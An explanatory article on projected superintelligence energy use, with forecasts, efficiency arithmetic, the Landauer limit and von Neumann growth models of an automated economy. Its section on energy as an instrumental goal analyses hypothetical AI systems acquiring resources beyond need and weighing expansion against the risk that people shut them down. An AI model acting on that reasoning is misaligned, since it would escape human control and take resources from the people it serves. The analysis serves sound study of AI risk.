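# How Much Energy a Superintelligence Could Produce, and Whether It Would Need Human Infrastructure

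## Background: power, energy and what AI runs on today

Superintelligence (ASI) means an AI system, or a population of them, far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some researchers and company founders who expect ASI also expect energy production to then grow to hundreds, thousands or even millions of times what humanity uses now. Sceptics reply that AI runs on power plants, chip factories and supply chains that people built and still operate, so it would soon stop running without human operators.

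That exchange mixes two questions. The first is whether AI could come to produce far more energy than humanity does, and the second is whether it could do without people and the infrastructure they run. Either could happen without the other. A gigantic energy system under AI control might still rely on human technicians for a few steps that no machine could do. A modest cluster of data centres with its own solar panels and repair robots could in principle operate without people while generating less power than a small country.

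### Power, energy and primary energy

Power is the rate at which energy is supplied or used. Energy is measured in joules and power in watts, and one watt is one joule per second. A 1,000-watt heater uses one kilowatt-hour, or 3.6 million joules, in an hour. Statistics usually give energy per year in terawatt-hours (TWh) or exajoules (EJ, a billion billion joules). Dividing either by the length of a year gives the average power, so 8,760 TWh in a year is an average of one terawatt (TW), or a trillion watts. A petawatt is a thousand terawatts. Power plants and solar panels "produce" energy only in the sense that they convert it from a form that is hard to use into one that is easier to use.

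The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), a yearly compilation of national figures, puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at 600.31 EJ, or about 19 TW. This is primary energy, mostly the heat content of unburned coal, oil and gas. Electricity generation came to 32,202 TWh, or about 3.7 TW. That equals about a fifth of the primary energy supply, but the share used to generate electricity is larger because power plants burn much more energy as fuel than they deliver as electricity. Roughly two-thirds of the energy in fossil fuels is wasted in combustion, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source*.

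Energy totals also depend on accounting rules. The Energy Institute counts the reactor's heat for nuclear plants, but only the electricity produced for dams, wind turbines and solar panels. In 2025, nuclear power therefore added 31 EJ to the total while producing about 10 EJ of electricity, whereas hydropower added 16 EJ while producing 16 EJ. A world that ran on solar panels could do the same work as today's with a much smaller energy total. Any claim that AI will use some multiple of humanity's energy can therefore vary by a factor of two or three, depending on what the speaker counts. This uncertainty is acceptable for a claimed multiple of a thousand but too large for a claimed multiple of two.

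### From a brain to a star

A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day runs on just under 100 watts, and the brain uses about 20 of those. The world's energy supply averages about 2,300 watts per person, roughly 23 times what the body uses.

AI and most other online services run in data centres, which are buildings full of computers. The usual source for their electricity use is the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. Its *Energy demand from AI* estimated that data centres used 415 TWh in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from April 2026, gives 485 TWh for 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts (GW, a billion watts). The Energy Institute publishes a much higher estimate for 2025 from the data company S&P Global, 787.8 TWh, or 90 GW. S&P Global starts from a database of individual facilities and assumes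 how heavily each one is used. Neither 2025 figure is a metered total, and the true figure could lie between them or somewhat outside that range. Both are less than half a percent of world energy supply.

AI accounts for only part of this. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) put AI's share of data-centre use at 10 to 20% in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a research note from Forethought. That is probably too low now, because consumption by AI-focused data centres grew 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centres, according to the IEA.

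The table compares these figures with the sunlight that falls on the Earth and the Sun's total output. An explanation of the last column follows.

| | Average power | Compared with world energy supply | Kardashev type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human brain | 20 W | one trillionth | −0.47 |
| A human body | 100 W | five trillionths | −0.40 |
| A large AI data centre | 100 MW to 1 GW | 1/190,000 to 1/19,000 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
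| All data centres, 2025 (IEA) | 55 GW | 1/340 | 0.47 |
| All human bodies together | 0.8 TW | 1/23 | 0.59 |
| World electricity generation, 2025 | 3.7 TW | 1/5 | 0.66 |
| World energy supply, 2025 | 19 TW | 1 | 0.73 |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 173,000 TW | 9,100 times | 1.12 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | 20 trillion times | 2.06 |

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who was working out what sort of radio signals an extraterrestrial civilisation could send, sorted civilisations by the power at their disposal. His Type I stood for the Earth of his own day, at about 4 TW. Type II had the whole output of a star and Type III that of a galaxy. Carl Sagan later proposed decimals and moved Type 1 up to 10¹⁶ watts, and the version in common use now follows a formula, with P in watts:

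K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Each tenth of a point on the scale is a factor of ten in power, and each whole point is a factor of ten billion. Humanity, at 0.73, would therefore have to multiply its energy supply by more than 500 to reach Type 1, even though the number makes it look nearly three-quarters of the way there. The scale measures power and doesn't predict whether a civilisation would want more of it. It is convenient here because the forecasts about AI and energy range from 0.7 to 2, almost its whole length.

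The table does show that present energy use is far below the natural supply. Davidson and colleagues estimate that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy capture about 3,000 times, and that solar power in space could raise it by a further factor of a billion. Three thousand times today's 19 TW is 57,000 TW, a third of the sunlight that reaches the planet, so the first estimate assumes covering or otherwise exploiting much of the globe, and it leaves aside the effects of the heat. The second estimate is cautious, since the Sun's full output is about seven billion times those 57,000 TW.

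### Doubling times

How soon anyone could get from one row of the table to another depends on the growth rate. A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every year, and the easiest way to state such a rate is by its doubling time T. Starting from P₀, the quantity after t years is

P(t) = P₀ × 2^(t/T)

and dividing 70 by the yearly percentage gives T in years, near enough. World energy supply rose 1.7% in 2025, which means a doubling time of about 41 years. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. At the 2025 rate, then, a thousandfold increase would take some 410 years, while with a doubling time of one year it would take ten.

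The time required grows much more slowly than the target. A millionfold increase needs twenty doublings instead of ten, and matching the Sun's entire output needs about 44. Those 44 doublings would take 1,800 years at the present pace, or 44 years if production doubled annually. Kardashev assumed growth of 1% a year and concluded that humanity would reach the power of a star after 3,200 years. People who expect something similar within a human lifetime accept his arithmetic but assume a shorter doubling time, T.

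History offers some guide to what T can be. World energy demand grew sixfold over the 75 years covered by the Energy Institute's series, doubling every 29 years. Parts of the system have grown much faster. Installed solar capacity rose from 226 GW at the end of 2015 to 2,392 GW at the end of 2025, doubling about every three years, with human workers building the factories and installing the panels. But solar started from a small base and could draw labour, steel, glass and coal-fired electricity from an economy many times its size. A sector can outgrow the economy around it for a while, but the economy as a whole has no larger supplier to draw on. The solar record therefore shows that people can multiply one kind of energy machine quickly, but it is much weaker evidence about multiplying everything at once.

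### What an AI system physically depends on

An AI model is a very large file of numbers that does nothing until chips run it. Those chips are made in fabs, factories that etch circuits into silicon wafers. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, describes the wider supply chain in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence (January 2026): mines for high-purity quartz, plants that turn the quartz into wafers, lithography machines that print the patterns, buildings to house the finished chips, and power sources to run them. Each of these has its own suppliers. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data fast enough to keep them busy, and the IEA expects the current shortage of it to last at least until the end of 2027. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) also lists advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one unit, among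 the constraints that hold up new data centres on a timeline of years. The others are gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines. Spending more doesn't remove these constraints immediately. Companies placed 70% more orders for gas turbines in 2025, which created a queue.

The chips then have to stay powered and cool. By 2027 a single rack in an advanced data centre, a cabinet about as big as a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, on the IEA's figures, and the cooling system has to remove as much heat as 30 domestic gas boilers produce. The load can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, so operators install batteries to smooth it. They also keep backup generators for when the grid fails. Some American developers are building gas plants on site to avoid the wait for a grid connection, and the IEA calculates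 that a reliable on-site supply takes 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand. Pumps wear out, chips fail and storms bring down power lines, and at present people do almost all the work of finding and repairing these faults. Cotra compares this upkeep to the way a living body constantly repairs itself, and argues that AI systems could do without humans only once they operated enough machinery to do all of it and to make new chips. She calls AI in that position self-sufficient, and no AI system is close to it today.

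### The argument, premise by premise

The sceptics' objection is thus plainly correct about the present. Whether it stays correct is what the two sides dispute, and the case for a vast AI-run energy system that no longer needs people rests on a chain of five premises:

1. Machines can replace human labour in production, which includes mining, construction and repair as well as office work.
2. Production without human labour can copy itself quickly, with factories, robots and power plants making more factories, robots and power plants.
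3. Physical limits lie far above present energy use.
4. AI systems would have reason to expand towards those limits.
5. Humans would then be neither needed nor automatically provided for.

How completely the first premise holds strongly affects both how large the system can get and whether anyone could halt it by walking off the job. Suppose automation removed 95% of the human work behind each unit of output and the other 5% stayed manual. The same workforce could then support at most twenty times today's output. For a thousandfold increase, the human work per unit would have to fall to 0.1% of today's level.

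The premise about physical limits is the best supported of the five, as the table suggests, but it proves the least by itself. Davidson and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI and robots build more chips. They deliberately set aside human constraints to calculate how far an automated economy could grow, if there is one, and they add that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reached that limit.

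The fourth premise concerns the AI's motive, but human motives might be enough. A company or government that owned self-copying factories could order the expansion even if the AI had no wish to expand. The fifth premise does not follow from the other four. Pensioners do no paid work, yet in many countries they live decently because laws and families provide for them. The fifth premise is that an AI-run economy would not already have any such arrangement.

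## How much energy AI systems are projected to use, and how much they would need

A claim that AI will use a thousand times humanity's energy could be about supply, need or appetite. Supply is the sunlight and fuel that a sufficiently capable builder could tap. Need is the power that a superintelligence must have to think and act at all. Appetite is the power that it would acquire if more power served its goals. The three differ by many powers of ten, yet people often quote supply figures as if they settled need or appetite. Supply is enormous, need is probably modest, and appetite depends on goals that nobody has yet observed.

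### What people have projected

Few long-range energy models treat AI as a separate user of power. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) point out this gap in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* and add an AI computing sector to one such model, the Global Change Analysis Model, for scenarios of the United States. The very large figures come from outside these models, mostly from AI researchers, forecasters and one company founder.

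Davidson and colleagues estimated how much computing an automated industry could power before it was using all the available sunlight. They put the ceiling on energy capture at 3,000 times the present level on Earth, with a further billionfold increase in space. They estimated that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share might rise a hundredfold. Combined with the 3,000-fold rise in energy capture, that would give AI chips on Earth 300,000 times the power they had. The researchers present this as a rough note and give neither a date for reaching the ceiling nor a probability of reaching it.

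Carl Shulman, a researcher on the consequences of advanced AI, estimates how much labour a similar supply of energy could run. In Rob Wiblin's interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he supposes that machines harvest 5 to 10% of the roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that reach the top of the atmosphere. Shared among eight billion people, that is at least a million watts each. If computers and robots became as efficient as biology, this could run either 50,000 brain-equivalents of AI per person at 20 watts apiece or 10,000 human-sized robots at 100 watts, but not both, since each would use all the power. Shulman values the AI's work at more than $50 billion a year per person, assuming each brain-equivalent earns $100 an hour around the clock. Those figures give about $44 billion, but the difference hardly matters, because nobody would pay today's wages in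 a world with that much skilled labour.

A million watts per person is 8,000 TW in total, about 420 times present energy supply. Shulman chose the harvest partly to stay near the energy use that the Earth can sustain. The introduction to the interview also describes countries that hold back from automation and then face rivals with economies 10, 100 and finally 1,000 times as large as their own. Those multiples measure output, and they depend on AI that matches top professionals while using about as much power as a brain. A thousandfold rise in output might take far less than a thousand times the energy if the added output were mostly software and medical advice, but energy use would rise much more nearly in proportion if it were buildings and machines.

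Forecasts with dates are rarer. In 2023 Oliver Habryka moderated a written debate, *AI Timelines*, among Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI; Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy; and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch. He asked them when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and when "the energy consumption of humanity or its descendants" would be a thousand times greater. For jobs, the median estimates were 4 years away for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil, meaning each thought the true date was equally likely to be earlier or later. Kokotajlo put the thousandfold rise in energy use about four years after the automation of remote work, so around 2031. Erdil's median for it was 2177.

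Erdil explained his late date partly by a "general skepticism of arguments that imply wild conclusions". He thought one could tell compelling stories both for and against a thousandfold rise within 10 or 20 years, and he did not trust himself to judge between them. Kokotajlo replied that building models and arguing over them is a better guide to whether a conclusion is true than how wild it sounds. A reader later asked him what would take four years. He distinguished between AI that can do remote work, robots that can do all the rest, and an economy that has actually replaced its workers, which he expected to come last.

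A thousandfold rise takes ten doublings. If they begin when remote work becomes automatable, Kokotajlo's forecast requires one about every five months. That is more than twice as fast as the yearly doubling of output that Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, derives for a fully automated economy. Erdil is the sceptic in this debate, but even his median forecast of 154 years requires a doubling about every 15 years, almost twice as fast as world energy demand has grown since the middle of the twentieth century.

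One commenter on *AI Timelines* gave less than a 0.1% chance that energy use would rise a thousandfold in 10 to 20 years. He noted that it had grown only tenfold in the last century and that people take 5 to 10 years to build a large power plant. A reply agreed that nothing resembling human industrial society could grow that fast, but argued that an economy redesigned by superintelligences could. The forecast concerns an economy in which people don't do the building, and the dispute is over whether one could exist. The historical record can't settle this, though it is good evidence about economies in which people do the building.

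All three debaters have since changed their dates for AI. Erdil shortened his forecast for the automation of remote jobs from 40 years to 30. Cotra shortened hers substantially because AI systems had improved at tasks of a few hours almost twice as fast as she expected, although she still found them of little use to her outside programming. Kokotajlo at one point moved his date for superintelligence later, to about 2034, according to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*. *AI 2040*, a later scenario from his organisation, the AI Futures Project, puts superintelligence in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments do nothing to delay it. With the same four-year lag, those two dates would put the thousandfold rise in energy in the mid to late 2030s.

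Elon Musk's figure is the largest that a company head has attached to a business plan. He gave it in a memo of 2 February 2026 on the merger of his rocket company SpaceX with his AI company xAI, which, as Scientific American reported, he signed and SpaceX posted on its website. To harness a millionth of the Sun's energy, he wrote there, would take "over a million times more energy than our civilization currently uses", a passage that TechRadar's *Elon Musk says a sentient sun built from a million satellites* quotes in full. The claim is true, and it understates the multiple:

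3.8 × 10²⁶ W × 10⁻⁶ = 3.8 × 10²⁰ W

3.8 × 10²⁰ W / 1.9 × 10¹³ W = 20 million

A millionth of the Sun's power is about 2,000 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so nobody could collect it here. Musk's target is an ambition, and he set no date for it. In the same memo, which Fortune (2026) reported, he estimated that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years. He was also using the memo to argue for a merger. Of all these figures, only Kokotajlo's and Erdil's are forecasts of energy use. Davidson and colleagues state a limit, and Shulman calculates what a given supply could run.

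### The argument that energy rules out superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, draw the opposite lesson from enormous numbers. They argue that a superintelligence would need so much power that nobody could build one with present computers. Their estimate is a product of four factors:

E = E_brain × f × G × s

E_brain is the power of one human brain, which the estimate puts at 12 W. The factor f is how many times more energy a computer uses than a brain for the same computation. G is the number of brains the superintelligence has to match, which the estimate sets at 8 billion on the grounds that human achievement is collective. The margin by which it has to beat them is s, set at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's.

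The estimate depends almost entirely on f. To calculate f, Stiefel and Coggan start from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain down to its cells and molecules. A simulation of 10 million neurons drew 270 kW. They multiply by 10 to reach a whole mouse brain and by another 1,000 to reach a human one, which gives 2.7 GW. The simulation also ran about 30,000 times slower than real time, taking more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity, so they multiply again by 30,000. They arrive at f = 2.7 × 10¹³.

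With these values the formula gives 7.8 × 10²⁴ W, about 2% of the Sun's output. If the superintelligence only has to beat a single human brain, the formula gives 970 TW, roughly 50 times the world's energy supply. Stiefel and Coggan conclude that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future without radical advances in engineering, perhaps ones that imitate biology.

Dividing 2.7 GW by 12 W gives a ratio of 225 million, but the paper's figure is 900 million, an error that makes all its later figures four times too high. The corrected estimate for a single brain is about 240 TW, still 13 times what humanity uses, so superintelligence remains infeasible under the paper's assumptions.

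A more serious problem is that f compares a brain with a computer simulating a brain's cells, and a simulation can take vastly more energy than doing the same job another way. Stiefel and Coggan write that a car differs from an ox but must do the same work to pull a cart a given distance. By that analogy, f measures the energy needed to simulate every muscle fibre of the ox. They anticipate this objection and answer that any machine would have to do the same amount of computation. They allow that a model without the biological detail might save a factor of a thousand, but say that "clever" code would not save more than that.

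That reply can be tested against existing machines. After the correction for arithmetic, matching one human brain in real time would take 81 TW, and the thousandfold saving reduces that to 81 GW. The IEA estimates that all the world's data centres drew about 55 GW in 2025, so by this reckoning they could not match one person even if they ran nothing but AI. Yet Binder reports that AI systems have begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, and that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Those companies use only a fraction of the world's data centres, and they serve a great many customers at once.

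Stiefel and Coggan could answer that such systems lack true intelligence, which they define as including agency, adaptation and the highest human abilities, and not merely success in limited domains. But then the energy calculation would no longer support their argument. If a machine can do the work of mathematicians and programmers on an affordable amount of power, it needs no more power when it is called unintelligent.

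The other factors in the formula increase the energy requirement much less than they seem to. If f is 1, meaning that computers are exactly as efficient as brains, a machine that outperforms all eight billion people by a factor of three needs 3 × 8 billion × 12 watts, or 288 GW. That is less than a tenth of the world's electricity generation. Whether energy is an obstacle therefore depends on how efficient the hardware and software are.

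### A server against a brain

Computer makers measure speed in floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. Each operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and a petaflop per second (PFLOP/s) is a thousand trillion operations per second. A server with eight AI chips delivers about 30 PFLOP/s and draws about 12 kW when it works at the low numerical precision that is enough for AI models. It therefore uses 12,000 W / 30, or about 400 W per PFLOP/s.

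Estimating a brain's computing power in FLOP/s takes some guesswork, because neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic. Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy compared several methods of estimating how much computing power would be enough to match what a brain does. One method counts the signals that pass through synapses, the junctions between neurons. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's central estimate was 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 1 PFLOP/s.

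At the central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the server needs 400 W to match a brain, which uses 20 W, so the server is 20 times less efficient. The range of estimates matters more than the central one, because it spans four orders of magnitude. If 10¹³ FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, the server needs only 4 W and is already five times more efficient. If it takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the server needs 40 kW, about 2,000 times as much as the brain.

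The table puts this server beside the machines in Stiefel and Coggan's paper and the figure that Davidson and colleagues use for current chips.

| | Operations per joule | Power for 1 PFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Computer in the Blue Brain simulation | 5 × 10⁹ | 185 kW |
| Frontier, the fastest supercomputer in 2023 | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 12.5 kW |
| The server in the example | 2.5 × 10¹² | 400 W |
| Current chips, on Davidson and colleagues' figure | 10¹³ | 100 W |
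| A human brain, if it does 1 PFLOP/s | 5 × 10¹³ | 20 W |

The first two machines use more energy per operation partly because they do scientific calculations at higher precision. Even so, the computer behind Stiefel and Coggan's figure used about 460 times more energy per operation than the example server. The rest of the difference between their conclusion and this one comes from the number of operations they require. They estimate that a brain takes 14.6 exaflops, or 14,600 PFLOP/s, even before they correct for the slowness of the simulation.

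With the server's figures and a 20 W brain, f is 20. If we keep their margin of 3, their formula gives 1,200 W for a machine that beats a single brain, about as much as a hair dryer uses. Their own figure was 970 TW. A machine that beats all of humanity together would need 9.6 TW, or half the world's present energy supply. Across Carlsmith's range, the figure for beating humanity runs from 96 GW to 960 TW, so energy could be anything from a minor constraint to a severe one. But an AI system can be far more capable than any human without replacing eight billion people at once. Even at the upper end of the range, beating one brain threefold would take 120 kW, which is a manageable amount.

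A large data centre drawing one gigawatt could run 2.5 million brain-equivalents at 400 W each. Because they could run around the clock, they would work about as many hours as 11 million full-time employees. These figures are somewhat high, because the server's 12 kW excludes the building's cooling and real programs rarely keep chips fully busy. If the chips reached only a third of their rated speed, each brain-equivalent would need 1,200 W, and the same gigawatt would support about 830,000.

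Training, the one-off process that produces a model, takes additional energy. Davidson and colleagues estimate that all the learning in a human lifetime takes 10²⁴ operations. In early 2025 they assumed that training a model two generations after GPT-4 would take 10²⁹, a hundred thousand times as many. On servers like the one above, that would use 11 TWh, about 2% of the electricity that data centres used in 2025. A 1.3 GW supply would deliver that much in a year. An AI system can therefore need far more computation to learn than a human does and still be trained with today's power supply, particularly since many copies can share the result of one training run.

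How much these estimates depend on the brain as a yardstick is open to dispute. Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Moore's Law* reproduces an argument ridiculing the method. According to that argument, nobody would infer from the brain's 20 watts that human-level AI must also draw 20 watts, since machines use energy so differently, and there is no better reason to expect them to need the brain's amount of computation. The objection is fair against anyone who treats 400 W as a measurement. But a machine might need either far more computing than a brain, because its methods are clumsy, or far less, because it skips things that evolution had to include. Shulman's example of the latter is arithmetic, at which computers overtook people with a tiny fraction of a brain's computing power.

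Energy needs can also be estimated from the work an AI system does. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, bases its estimate on the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that a model has to process to do a day's work. Its first version assumed about 140 million tokens for an eight-hour day. After a reader supplied data from real use of one model, the author cut this to about 10 million. The change made energy look like a less immediate obstacle to modest use of AI, though still a potential obstacle to very rapid, large-scale deployment. This 14-fold correction is large, but much smaller than Carlsmith's range of four orders of magnitude. Measurements of this kind should narrow the uncertainty faster than further study of neurons.

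All these figures cover only the energy used for thinking. A superintelligence that also ran mines, robots and factories would need more power, depending on what it was making.

### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a floor under the energy cost of ordinary computing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer, of IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least a certain amount of heat:

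E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 K, E is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J, so one joule is enough for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. Erasure takes energy because it merges two possible states of the memory into one. This reduces the disorder in the memory, so disorder must increase somewhere else, in the form of heat.

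Davidson and colleagues convert this into operations by counting the bits erased in one step of arithmetic. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers turns 16 bits into 8, which erases at least 8 bits, and intermediate steps erase a few more. They round the total up to 10, which gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about 3 million times their figure for current chips and 12 million times the efficiency of the example server.

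At the thermodynamic limit, a petaflop per second would take about 33 millionths of a watt. Eight billion brain-equivalents, which need 3.2 TW on today's servers, would run on about 270 kW, the same power that the Blue Brain computer drew to simulate a tenth of a mouse brain. Nobody knows how to build anything like that, and practical machines must use extra energy to run fast and avoid errors. But the human brain is also far from the limit. Assuming it performs 1 PFLOP/s, it uses about 600,000 times the minimum power that physics requires. Stiefel and Coggan think it "completely improbable" that silicon chips could surpass brains on energy efficiency. They may be right, but thermodynamics doesn't rule it out.

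Epoch estimates that the present type of chip could still become about 200 times more efficient, a figure Davidson and colleagues adopt. If that improvement started from the example server, a brain-equivalent would need 2 W instead of 400 W, a tenth of what the brain uses. Eight billion of them would then draw 16 GW, well under a third of what data centres already use.

The Landauer limit applies only to operations that destroy information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough of its intermediate results to run every step backwards, could in principle use even less energy. Stiefel and Coggan agree, but doubt that such a machine could run fast enough for a superintelligence. Their doubt doesn't affect whether energy rules out superintelligence, because ordinary irreversible computers could become a million times more efficient before reaching the Landauer limit.

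### Energy as an instrumental goal

If a superintelligence could run on the output of one power station, a thousandfold rise in energy use needs some other explanation. The usual one is that energy is an instrumental goal, something worth having because it helps with many other goals. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, made the argument in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Neither supposes that an AI would be greedy or enjoy having power. Their argument, set out with its assumptions in view, is roughly this:

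1. A superintelligence has goals, and it chooses actions by how well they serve those goals.
2. More energy helps with almost any goal.
3. The extra energy is worth more to the system than the effort, delay and risk of getting it.
4. Nothing in its goals, its training or its surroundings prevents the expansion.

It follows that the system will acquire far more energy than it needs to run.

The argument's assumption about goals does not hold for every highly capable system. A system that answers questions and then stops can be far more capable than any human without having plans for the world's energy supply. But customers pay for systems that finish long tasks by themselves, and such a system has to choose its steps by their results. The argument applies more strongly as the tasks become longer and more open-ended.

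It is hard to deny that energy helps at least a little with almost any goal, since, as Omohundro argued, all computation and physical action use space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work). How much it helps depends on the goal. Shulman gives the example of weather forecasting. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors grow until they ruin the forecast, and an economy a trillion times larger might extend a local forecast by only about a week. An AI whose only goal was to predict storms would soon gain almost nothing from more energy. But an AI whose goal was to build as many telescopes as possible would gain about as much from the thousandth petawatt as from the first, at least until it ran short of materials.

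Shulman says that each doubling of the world's computing power has historically brought about a fifth of a doubling in the computer industry's revenue, because computers could do only a small part of the work in the economy and the rest didn't keep up. If the returns to energy were like that, a thousandfold increase in energy use would multiply the value produced by 1,000^0.2, or about four. Shulman expects the fraction to rise from one-fifth to one or more as AI becomes able to do the rest of the work, and the same increase would then multiply the value by at least 1,000. The motive to expand the energy supply therefore depends partly on how complete automation is, and would be much weaker in a half-automated economy.

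Another reply is that a system may have a goal it can finish or achieve well enough, such as curing a disease or keeping a city's lights on. Bostrom answers that a system with a limited goal may still use unlimited resources. An AI told to make exactly one million paperclips can never be certain that it has counted correctly, and it could always spend more resources on checking. This argument holds for a system that cares only about its chance of success and faces no downside to pursuing it. The argument is weaker when expansion carries risks. Suppose the system is already 99% sure of success. All the energy in the solar system can then raise its chances by at most one percentage point, so if seizing that energy brings even a 2% risk that people shut the system down, it does better by staying as it is. Bostrom's conclusion holds again if the system is powerful enough to make that risk negligible.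 Whether the third assumption, about costs, is correct therefore depends on the balance of power as well as on the goal.

Satiable goals also offer less protection when there are many AI systems instead of one. Suppose that 99% of the energy supply belongs to systems that don't seek more, and 1% to systems that reinvest everything and double their supply each year. After seven years, the second group has 1.28 times the original total supply, which is more than the first group has. A few insatiable systems are therefore enough to produce a vast energy economy, unless the other systems or humans stop them.

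An AI might also do more thinking by using better software and chips instead of more power stations. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could improve by a factor of about 10¹³ and chip technology by about 10⁶, while energy on Earth would allow only 10⁵ times as many chips as today. On those rough figures, most of the possible growth in AI capability requires no additional energy. Software improvements need no mines or building sites, so an AI trying to improve quickly would probably start with them.

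This shows that energy use can lag far behind capability, perhaps for a long time, but not that it would level off. The factors multiply, so a system with an open-ended goal benefits from both better software and more power, and each gain in efficiency makes an extra watt more useful. Physical work also leaves less room for saving energy. Putting a kilogram into low orbit takes at least about 33 million joules, however well designed the launch system is, and producing metals and cement takes a minimum amount of energy too. An AI whose goals concern knowledge could keep its energy use low for much longer than one whose goals concern physical things.

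Developers might prevent the expansion by training a system to prefer modest means, or governments might do so by limiting how much power it controls. Omohundro and Bostrom describe what an agent has reason to do if nothing in its goals weighs against it, and they would not have warned about this tendency if they had thought it impossible to counter. Expansion is harder to prevent when countries compete. In Shulman's scenario, a country that refuses to expand falls behind one that does, first in wealth and then in military strength. Each side wants more than the other has, so no absolute amount of energy is enough.

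## How fast a fully automated economy could grow

Rivals competing to have the most energy can still expand only as fast as their factories produce power plants, machines and more factories. In today's economy the workforce sets an even tighter limit, because factories can't make workers, and extra machines add little output without extra people to run them. A firm that buys a second excavator, for example, needs a second driver. Binder points out that this is why people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment.

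If robots and AI could do all the work, factories could make workers as well as goods. Growth would then depend on how quickly the whole industrial system, from mines to chip fabs, could build a copy of itself.

### The Von Neumann growth rate

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output in the best proportions. This is called the von Neumann growth rate.

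Suppose an economy consists of 100 identical machines that need no operators. In a year, a machine can either smelt 30 tonnes of steel or build one new machine out of 10 tonnes of steel. Five machines in every hundred wear out each year. The best split puts 25 machines on steel and 75 on building, because the 25 then smelt 750 tonnes, exactly what the other 75 use. The economy gains 75 machines a year and loses 5, so its growth rate is

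g = 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70 a year

If new machines start work as soon as they are ready, growth compounds continuously and the economy doubles in 70/70 years, or about one year. Growth depends heavily on how machines are divided between steel and building. With 75 machines on steel and 25 on building, the economy would gain only 20 machines a year, take three and a half years to double, and pile up steel it couldn't use.

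If every machine needs an operator and the human workforce grows by 1% a year, nearly all the new machines would stand idle. Suppose instead that robots can do the operators' jobs, and that a robot takes a fifth as much steel and building work as a machine. Each pair of machine and robot then takes as much as 1.2 machines, so the 75 builders complete 62.5 pairs a year. After wear, the economy grows at 0.575 a year, doubling every 1.2 years. Robots that took ten times as much steel and building work would still remove the limit set by the human workforce, but growth would fall to 0.20 a year.

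### Binder's calculation

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts from 2026, Binder does the same calculation with 398 American industries. His main source is the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what every industry buys from every other. He combines them with records of the buildings and equipment that each industry holds and how fast these wear out. The condition for balanced growth is

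x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry. Ax is what the industries use up in production, such as the steel in a car, and Dx is what replaces worn-out equipment. B gives the equipment and buildings required per unit of yearly output, so gBx is the new capital needed for growth at rate g. The Von Neumann growth rate is the only value of g at which every industry has positive output.

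Binder assumes full automation and no other new technology. He starts with free labour, then adds costs and delays one at a time. In the table, emergency staffing means all plants run around the clock, as in wartime, stopping only for maintenance. The last column of growth rates leaves out even those stops, so it is a theoretical maximum.

| Cumulative steps | Growth per year, current hours | Growth per year, emergency staffing | Growth per year, no stops | Doubling time, emergency staffing |
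|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 0.8 years |
| Add robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 0.9 years |
| Add mining and fuel costs | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.0 years |
| Add construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1.2 years |
| Add consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 2.2 years |

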